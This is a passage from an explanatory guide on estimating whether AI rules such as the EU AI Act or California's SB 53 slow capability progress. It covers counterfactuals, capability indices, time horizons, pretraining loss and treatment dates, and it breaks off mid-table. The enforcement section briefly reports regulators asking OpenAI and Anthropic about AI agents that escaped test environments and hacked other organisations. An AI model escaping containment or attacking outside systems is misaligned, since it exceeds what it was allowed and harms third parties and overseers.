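# How to estimate whether regulation slows AI capability progress

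## What a regulatory slowdown is and why it must be estimated

A regulatory slowdown is the difference between the progress AI capabilities make under a rule and the progress they would have made without it. The rule might be the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, or California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. We can observe how capable models became after such a law passed but not how capable they would have become without it, so we have to estimate the size of the slowdown, and even whether there is one.

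Governments are already acting on guesses about whether regulation slows AI progress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". A month earlier the European Commission had proposed loosening the EU's AI rules.

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, reviews the evidence that critics of AI rules usually offer. Much of it concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Researchers have linked GDPR to lower revenue, less venture funding and a shift from radical to incremental products. One paper covering 61 countries found that firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost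 on average 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the law took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline. Critics also note that the United States has far more of the largest technology companies than Europe, and that Europe holds only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

It is hard to estimate an effect on AI progress from this evidence, because GDPR is a privacy law and profits are a poor measure of capabilities. Europe also has fragmented legal regimes and smaller venture capital markets, which would hold back its start-ups regardless of AI law. Studies of start-ups are further limited because researchers mostly see the ones that survived. Vinals Musquera and Brennen conclude that the findings on regulation itself are mixed. They see more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment.

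Some evidence also suggests that regulation is not what holds AI back. *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, points out that the EU's share of global high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, before GDPR or the AI Act applied. China regulates its developers heavily and often changes the rules, yet Bruegel cites an estimate that its best models were only two months behind American ones. According to Lawfare, more than 700 generative models had completed China's mandatory filing by the end of 2025.

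But this is no better as a measurement. Under lighter rules, China's developers might have been level with America's, or further behind. A European gap that opened before 2018 could still have widened afterwards because of the law. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) found no absolute decline in EU patenting after GDPR or the AI Act, but patenting might have grown faster without them, which is why the paper also compares the EU with other economies. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run harm of AI regulation lies in products and innovations that never come to exist. That may be right, but there is no record from which to count them.

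### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same developers or the same country without the rule. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024) states that the counterfactual "cannot be observed, and so must be estimated". If Y₁ is the capability a developer reaches with the rule and Y₀ is the capability it would have reached without it, the treatment effect of the rule is Y₁ − Y₀, but the data only ever contain one of these two terms. A negative effect means that the rule slowed the developer down.

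Suppose a developer in a regulated country gained 8 points on some capability scale in the year before a rule and 12 points in the year after. In that second year, researchers everywhere began using a better training method, and developers in a country without the rule, who had also been gaining 8 points a year, gained 15. If the regulated developer would have done as well as they did without the rule, its counterfactual gain is 15 points and the effect of the rule is 12 − 15 = −3 points. Comparing only the regulated developer's two years would make the rule appear to have helped by 4 points, because that comparison includes the effect of the better training method.

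The training method here is a confounder, a factor other than the rule that affects the outcome and whose influence a careless analyst would mistake for the rule's effect. The unregulated developers are the comparison group, which supplies the missing Y₀. According to *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, the UK government's guide to judging such studies, a counterfactual should be subject to all the same influences as the regulated group except the policy.

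That condition is difficult to meet in AI. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) notes that the AI Act binds any provider in the world whose models reach users in the EU. If the comparison developers in the example also sell there, and the rule reduced their gain by 2 points, they would have gained 17 without it. The true effect on the regulated developer is then −5, but the study's estimate is still −3.

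### How a rule could reach a model's capabilities

The causal chain from an AI rule to its outcome is long. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's general manual on evaluation, advises evaluators to write down the whole of such a chain before measuring anything, with the assumption behind each link and the reasons it might fail.

A regulatory slowdown starts with compliance work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank, compared nine legal and voluntary frameworks for advanced models and found the same four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, assess the model's risks, mitigate them, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. Staff who do this work are not doing research, unless the company hires extra people for it. Much of the cost is fixed, so it is a greater burden for a company of fifty people than for one of five thousand. The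 effect is smaller than the amount of paperwork implies, partly because the state laws that passed largely mirror what the leading companies were already doing, and work a company would have done anyway is not an effect of the rule. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, expects AI to lower the cost of some compliance tasks as well, though regulation can still be costly.

Uncertainty about regulation can slow a company before there is any rule to comply with. If an investment is hard to reverse and the rules may change, waiting is rational, whatever the eventual rule requires. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a case from medical technology, where firms that introduce the first device in a new category spend about a third longer in the US approval process than later entrants. The delay shrinks once regulators issue objective guidance.

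The next link is access to data, for which there is some evidence on AI itself. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) reports on patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After GDPR, applicants more exposed to EU markets filed more patents for AI techniques that save data and fewer for data-intensive ones. Total AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen. Tomić and Dragičević found that the EU outperformed the United States in AI patents in the period around the AI Act. The two results concern different laws, so both could be true.

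Regulation could also drive away investment and researchers. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that compliance costs and possible fines under the AI Act could deter American investment in AI. Researchers might follow the investment to places with lighter rules. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness made that claim about Europe, but Tomić and Dragičević say its evidence was anecdotal. Their own patent records point to a net flow of AI talent from the United States to the EU.

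Investment pays for training compute, the arithmetic operations used to train a model, but governments can also affect compute directly. Lawfare reports that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the available domestic chips, to steer demand to Chinese manufacturers. Several American state bills apply only above a threshold of training compute, which gives a developer near the threshold a reason to train a smaller model. Developers may also pause training to run risk assessments, or leave out data they are unsure they are allowed to use.

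Release is the last stage, so delaying it for a filing or a legal opinion does not make the finished model less capable. The delay affects capabilities only if it holds up the next model, for instance because the company was counting on the revenue to fund it.

A rule could also speed things up at several of these links. A clear rule ends the waiting that an unclear one caused, and companies invest with more confidence when they expect the rules to last. A single national law could replace a patchwork of state laws and cut compliance work. Rules that make customers trust a product may raise the revenue that pays for the next one. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) gives the example of GSM, the mobile phone standard that the EU mandated while the United States let several standards compete. Nokia and Ericsson had worked closely on GSM, and in the 1990s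 they became world leaders in network equipment.

Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can stimulate innovation, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence that such rules redirect innovation and sometimes trigger it. The claim that they make firms more productive overall is more controversial. The record is weaker in digital technology. Lawmakers hoped GDPR would create a European industry in privacy-enhancing products, but it has not appeared. A single law can slow a developer through one mechanism and help it through another, so listing the mechanisms does not show whether the law slows or helps the developer overall.

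### Four effects that go by the same name

Someone who complains that a law "slows AI" may mean that users in one place get models later, that less development happens in one place, that a particular developer progresses more slowly, or that the world frontier (the highest capability any model has reached by a given date) advances more slowly. Any of these can happen without the others.

Late access is the easiest to document. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases, found that EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though programmers there could use the model from the first day through Anthropic's developer interface. Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In June 2026 the United States also blocked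 non-US citizens from using two finished Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

AI development can leave a country without slowing AI progress or delaying users' access to models. If a company moves a training team from Paris to London without losing time, France has less AI development, but French users still get the same models on the same day, and the company and the frontier advance as fast as before.

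A single developer can fall behind without any visible effect on its home country or the frontier. Mistral AI, based in Paris, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists that model at about 135 on the ECI and OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, at about 147. Suppose a rule had lowered Mistral's score by five points by tying up its researchers in compliance. Mistral's headcount and budget in Paris would have been the same, customers everywhere would have received the model on the same day, and the frontier would still have been 147.

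The frontier is the highest score achieved by any developer, so a rule can slow it much only by slowing all the developers near the top. At the end of 2025, the highest score in Epoch AI's table was Google DeepMind's, at 154, and the best from any other company was OpenAI's, at 152. Removing every Google DeepMind model from the table would lower the frontier by two points. This calculation holds the rivals' scores fixed, but without Google DeepMind, those companies might have worked less hard or hired its staff.

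A rule could also slow progress by deterring the founding of a company that would have overtaken every existing developer, which is closer to what the Cato Institute has in mind. The would-be founders stay in their old jobs in the same city, so the amount of development there does not fall. No existing developer slows down and no user waits longer than any other, but frontier capabilities are lower than they would have been without the rule.

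### A delay or a lower rate

A slowdown can also be either a one-time delay or a lasting drop in the rate of progress. A rule that requires a one-off effort, such as building a compliance department, might delay a developer by three months, after which it advances at its old speed. A rule that permanently takes up a tenth of the developer's research effort might lower its speed. Suppose that progress runs at one point a month without the rule and 10% slower, at 0.9 points a month, with it.

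| Months since the rule | Points gained without it | With a three-month delay | With a 10% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| 60 | 60 | 57 | 54 |

After one year, the delay looks worse, with a loss of 3 points against 1.2 for the lower rate. At thirty months the losses are equal. After five years the lower rate has caused twice the loss, which keeps growing by a tenth of a point every month. Ranking the two rules on one year of data would therefore give the wrong order for anyone who cares about the long run. It would also be hard to tell which effect a rule had, because a single measurement of the gap fits either.

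The unit also matters, because a slowdown can change in points without changing in months. If progress speeds up to two points a month, a developer that is three months behind is now six points behind, even though the rule has caused no further delay. A study therefore has to specify which unit it uses.

### Why before and after is not enough

The simplest way to estimate a slowdown is to compare progress before and after a law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and by Epoch AI's measurements, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes "striking advances" in areas from mathematics to coding in the year after California passed SB 53. If these comparisons measured the laws' effects, they would mean that regulation speeds up AI progress, perhaps doubling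 its pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ties the acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. They are a much more plausible cause than the AI Act, which hardly anyone credits with the acceleration. They are the confounder here, as the training method was in the earlier example. The Act may still have slowed progress. If progress would have become 2 times as fast without the Act but became 1.9 times as fast with it, the Act reduced the speed by 5%, even though the before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 90%.

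The UK government's guide ranks this design lowest for attributing a change to a policy, and accepts it only in the rare case where nothing else could plausibly explain the result. The design can overestimate or underestimate a policy's effect. If a chip shortage had delayed training in 2024, anyone making the same comparison would have blamed the AI Act for the delay.

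## Choosing a measure of capability progress

The pace of progress nearly doubled around the time of the AI Act as measured by the ECI, but not on every measure. Another common measure is how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and OpenAI's models hardly improved on it between early 2023 and late 2025. An analyst who used that measure could conclude that the Act nearly halted progress. The results differ because the two measures leave out different things.

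### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Each one is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The ECI combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a single number can describe a model's capability, and that its score on a benchmark is

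score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the difficulty, 73% if it is one unit above, and 88% if it is two units above.

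Only the scores are observable. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 of them for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so they had to anchor the scale. They set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

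Suppose an old model and a new one have only one benchmark in common, and it is so easy that both score above 99%, which hardly helps to tell them apart. The old model also scored 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, so its capability is 1 (all slopes in this example are 1). The new model scored 50% on a much harder benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is still unknown. A third model took both of these benchmarks. It scored 88% on the first, so its capability is 2, and 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The new model's capability is therefore also 3, two units above the old model's. In the real fit, many models provide such links, and the computer estimates all the numbers at once.

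Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the original fit, so one original unit is about 24 points. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A study should therefore take all its scores from one dated copy of the data.

Epoch AI's general index predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It does worse where developers specialise. Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. If a rule slowed progress in only one skill, perhaps by making developers leave certain data out of training, the general index might barely move. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for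 mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and one of those would be a better measure of such a rule's effect.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and for most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The agent usually needs much less time than the human.

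GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best public models have since reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The update estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, whereas METR's original estimate was seven months.

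The doubling time is more reliable for a study of regulation than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would affect all models in much the same way, so it matters less for comparing two developers than for measuring how capable one of them is.

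Time horizons mainly cover software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on other tasks may be slower. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding or mathematics and receives rewards for success. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage.

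Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results to get the loss.

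*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that the models gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most advances in AI draw on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so tracking that process is key to understanding the rest. Developers can also compute the loss before they release a model, so it could reveal progress that public benchmarks miss.

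Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. In a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on that index (137 against 149).

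Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they arrange training or format the test. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Loss would then no longer be a useful measure of the limit's effect, because it would stop falling at the limit while models kept improving through reinforcement learning.

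The first objection explains why OpenAI appears to have stood still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. The ECI captures this progress, but loss does not. An estimate of the AI Act's effect based on loss alone would therefore miss most of the progress the Act could have slowed.

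### From points to months

A gap in index points means little to most readers, so studies often convert it into months, most simply by dividing the gap by the rate of progress. In the earlier example, a rule lowered Mistral's score by five ECI points. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier gained 0.352 original units a year before April 2024, 0.689 a year after that date, and 0.55 a year overall. Once converted into ECI points, these rates imply quite different delays for the same five-point gap.

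| Rate of progress used | ECI points a year | Months in a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Whole period | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| After April 2024 | 16.4 | 3.7 |

The same five points take less time to gain when progress is faster. Even with a single rate for the whole period, the statistical uncertainty in that rate means the gain could take between 3.8 and 5.6 months.

The problem is much worse with loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to 27 months of progress at the old rate and less than four months at the new one. With time horizons, the lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two developers. A developer whose time horizon is half as long as the leader's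 is 3.6 months behind at the current rate and seven months behind at METR's original one.

Looking up when the frontier passed a given score avoids the need to choose a rate. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the ECI in June 2026 with 161 points. If a regulated developer's best model had scored 154 that month, it would have been about half a year behind, since the frontier had reached 154 by the end of 2025. This method works for measuring the gap between two real developers, but not for comparisons with a counterfactual, which has no release dates to look up.

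The rule may also have changed the rate itself. Suppose a developer would have gained 1.25 points a month without a rule and gains 1 point a month with it. After a year it has 12 points instead of 15. Dividing the 3-point gap by the rate without the rule gives 2.4 months, because the developer would have reached 12 points after 9.6 months without the rule. This is the delay so far, and the figure that fits the definition of a regulatory slowdown. Dividing by the rate with the rule gives 3 months, which is how much longer the developer will need to reach 15 points at its current pace. A study should also report the gap in points and the rate it used, so that readers can redo the conversion if the trend turns out to have changed.

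### Errors that look like an effect of regulation

Public measures miss models that companies have not released. If a rule adds three months of checks between the end of training and release, new models reach the public three months later, even if research inside the company continues as before. Researchers using the ECI would then mistake the later release for slower development. A rule that applies only to released models might also lead a company to keep its best model for internal use, where it can speed up research without appearing in any index.

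Outsiders have few ways to check. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures such as how they allocate their computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. These figures would help, but a series that starts in 2026 has no data from before the AI Act.

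Even public models can be missing from capability data. In mid-2026, METR had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. An analyst who does not notice such gaps may wrongly conclude that frontier capabilities have stopped improving.

Saturation can also make a fast developer look slow. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that improves from half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty to half a unit above it gains 24 percentage points. An equal improvement from three units above to four adds fewer than three points. METR's old task set ran into this problem in early 2026. METR used it to estimate a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, a rule could have halved the model's time horizon without anyone being able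 to tell.

Evaluators respond to saturation by adding harder tasks and revising their methods, but these changes cause errors of their own. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger task set and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Fixing a modelling mistake soon afterwards lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for older models by less (METR, 2026). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% drop is equivalent to a delay of more than a month. Anyone who combined uncorrected figures for the years before a law with corrected figures for the years after it would find a false slowdown.

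Some developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may understate how far behind they are. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the two-month gap that Bruegel cites may be too small. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

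The choice of scale can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose a regulated developer's time horizon grows from one hour to two while an unregulated developer's grows from four hours to six. The regulated developer gained less in hours (one against two) but more in doublings (1 against about 0.6), so the regulation seems to have slowed its progress on the first scale and sped it up on the second. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. If so, we can't use any of them to determine which answer is right.

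When growth is exponential, counting in doublings makes more sense than counting in hours, but some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer improving at a steady pace would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down, and if a law took effect at that point, the slowdown would be wrongly attributed to it. The best protection against this error is to compare developers at similar levels of capability and to check whether the result holds on a different scale.

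Finally, a rule can change the data by changing what developers disclose. The ECI relies partly on scores reported by developers, who may prefer to report their best ones. Suppose a developer tests a model several times and publishes its best result, 80%. A new transparency law then makes the developer publish the average, 75%. If the benchmark has a slope of 2 and the model has no other scores, the model's estimated capability would drop by more than three ECI points, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, although the model is no worse. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. A cautious study would use only those scores, or at least check that using only those scores gives the same result.

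### Patents and papers

Patent counts are a poor measure of frontier AI capabilities. Researchers used them to study GDPR and the AI Act because patents are easier to count than capabilities, and the records go back decades and cover every country. But a patent count gives the same weight to a new way of training reasoning models as to an AI system for sorting fruit, and most AI patents have nothing to do with the most capable models. The EU outdid the United States in AI patents in Tomić and Dragičević's data, even while Mistral trailed OpenAI by 12 ECI points.

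Frontier companies also have good reason not to patent their best ideas, since a patent application eventually reveals the invention to competitors. Anthropic made redactions in the METR assessment for the same reason. Pachocki writes that OpenAI decided to publish even its loss figures only after some consideration, because they show competitors where the company stands. Secrecy also affects paper counts. If competition intensifies, companies may publish fewer papers just as their models improve faster.

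Patent data also lag behind invention, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. At their current pace, time horizons would double five times in that period. A rule can also change how much companies patent or publish without changing how much they invent. For example, if a law forces a developer to describe its methods to a regulator, the developer can rely less on secrecy to protect them and has more reason to patent them.

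Patents and papers are better evidence of where research takes place and what kind it is than of capability progress. They can show the shift toward data-saving techniques after GDPR, for example, but even a large shift like that could leave the best models as capable as before.

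## Dating the rule and allowing for lags

To compare progress before and after a rule, a researcher has to choose a treatment date, the date from which the study counts the rule as having an effect. Most laws have several plausible dates, and a poor choice can hide a real slowdown or produce a false one.

### The many dates of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its main rules will not apply until August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the official dates. These matter most to developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude:

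| Date | Step | What changed for these developers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Nothing yet, as the draft had no rules for general-purpose models |
| 9 December 2023 | The Council and Parliament reach a political agreement | Binding rules become very likely |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | The deadlines become law |
| 2 August 2025 | The obligations start | New models must comply |
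| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers start | Breaches can lead to fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The transition period ends | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply too |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act is a poor treatment date for a study of frontier developers. The consultancy Edelman Global Advisory points out that general-purpose models had not fully emerged in 2021, and CSIS describes the EU scrambling to adapt the Act to generative AI in 2023. Developers could not have prepared in 2021 for duties that had not yet been drafted. The proposal date makes more sense for a study of AI patents in general, because the draft already covered many other kinds of AI.

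August 2025 is the natural date for the obligations, but it does not apply to every model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. OpenAI's o3 and Mistral Medium 3 came out in the spring of 2025, so they qualify for the extra time. A study that counts all of a developer's models as regulated from August 2025 will group models that had to comply together with models that did not yet have to.

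Lawmakers can also move a date after companies have prepared for it. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It took effect only on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Some companies had probably done much of the work to comply by then. A study that uses December 2027 as the treatment date would count any slowdown from that work as part of normal progress before the rule. The Omnibus did not move the main dates for general-purpose models.

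### Announcement and enforcement

For their first year, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models were not enforceable by fines. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, used the year for technical talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. Most developers of the most advanced models signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The AI Office said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" 2026, because the talks would continue.

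In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. But on 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Its capacity was still limited, with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

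As of 6 December 2026, the Commission has not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. In October it asked both companies about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open this month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

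Whether a study should use August 2025 or August 2026 depends on why developers comply. A company that wants to obey the law, or whose customers insist on it, will have made most of its changes by August 2025. A company that responds only to the threat of a fine may not change until August 2026, or until the Commission fines someone. Suppose the obligations alone slow a developer by 2 points a year and enforcement slows it by 1 more. A study that compares the years before and after August 2026 would find a slowdown of 1 point, which is correct for enforcement alone, but the Act as a whole slows the developer by 3 points a year.

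### Other rules with usable dates

Several other rules affect frontier developers, and many of their dates fall close together.

| Rule | Dates | What it requires of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures for generative AI | Issued July 2023, in force 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data; for public services that could influence opinion, pass a security assessment and file with the regulator |
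| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024, in force 22 January 2026 | Identify and reduce the risks of models above a threshold of training compute |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026, framework finished that August | Nothing mandatory; developers may give the government early access to models |
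| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, in force 1 January 2027 | File disclosures, publish a safety framework and report incidents |

The two state laws illustrate how an earlier rule can reduce the measurable effect of a later one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the amended RAISE Act closely tracks the Californian law. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. By January 2027, developers will already have done most of the work the RAISE Act requires in order to comply with California's law. A study of the RAISE Act's first year may therefore find almost no effect even if the two laws together have a large one.

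The executive order is the hardest rule to assign a date. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its own deadline of 1 August but would not disclose what the framework contains or when companies would start to use it. The White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore don't know when the review began to affect releases. Government testing may have affected some companies' releases before the order, since CSIS notes that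 Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to let a federal agency test their models before release.

Developers may also react to rules that are never adopted. After Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, a senior White House official said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only once proven safe. A developer planning a summer release had reason to prepare for a mandatory review, but the June order made review voluntary. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so any effect it had on developers came from their expectation that it might become law. If it did slow them, the years before SB 53 also include some effect of regulation.

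### The event-study regression

A change in behaviour before a rule applies, made because people expect the rule, is called anticipation. To look for it, a researcher can estimate the gap between regulated and unregulated developers separately for each period before and after the treatment date. The standard tool is the event-study regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖDᵢₜₖ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of points developer i gained in year t. αᵢ captures whatever makes developer i faster or slower in every year, and λₜ captures whatever affects all developers in a given year, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Dᵢₜₖ is 1 if developer i falls under the rule and year t is k years from the treatment date, and 0 otherwise. The first year under the rule is k = 0, and the year before it is k = −1. εᵢₜ is random variation.

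The regression can only measure the gap between groups in one year relative to the gap in another, so the researcher leaves one year out of the sum as the reference, usually k = −1. In a simple dataset with two groups, each coefficient βₖ equals the gap in year k minus the gap in the reference year.

With one year on each side of the date, only one coefficient is left, the change in the regulated group minus the change in the unregulated group. Economists call this difference-in-differences. In the earlier example of the better training method, the coefficient is (12 − 8) − (15 − 8) = −3. This equals the effect of the rule only if both groups would have changed equally without the rule, an assumption called parallel trends.

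Researchers usually plot the coefficients in order, with a confidence interval around each. The table gives the coefficients for four invented cases, with k = −4 as the reference year so that changes shortly before the rule are visible.

| Case | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Gradual effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 | −4 |
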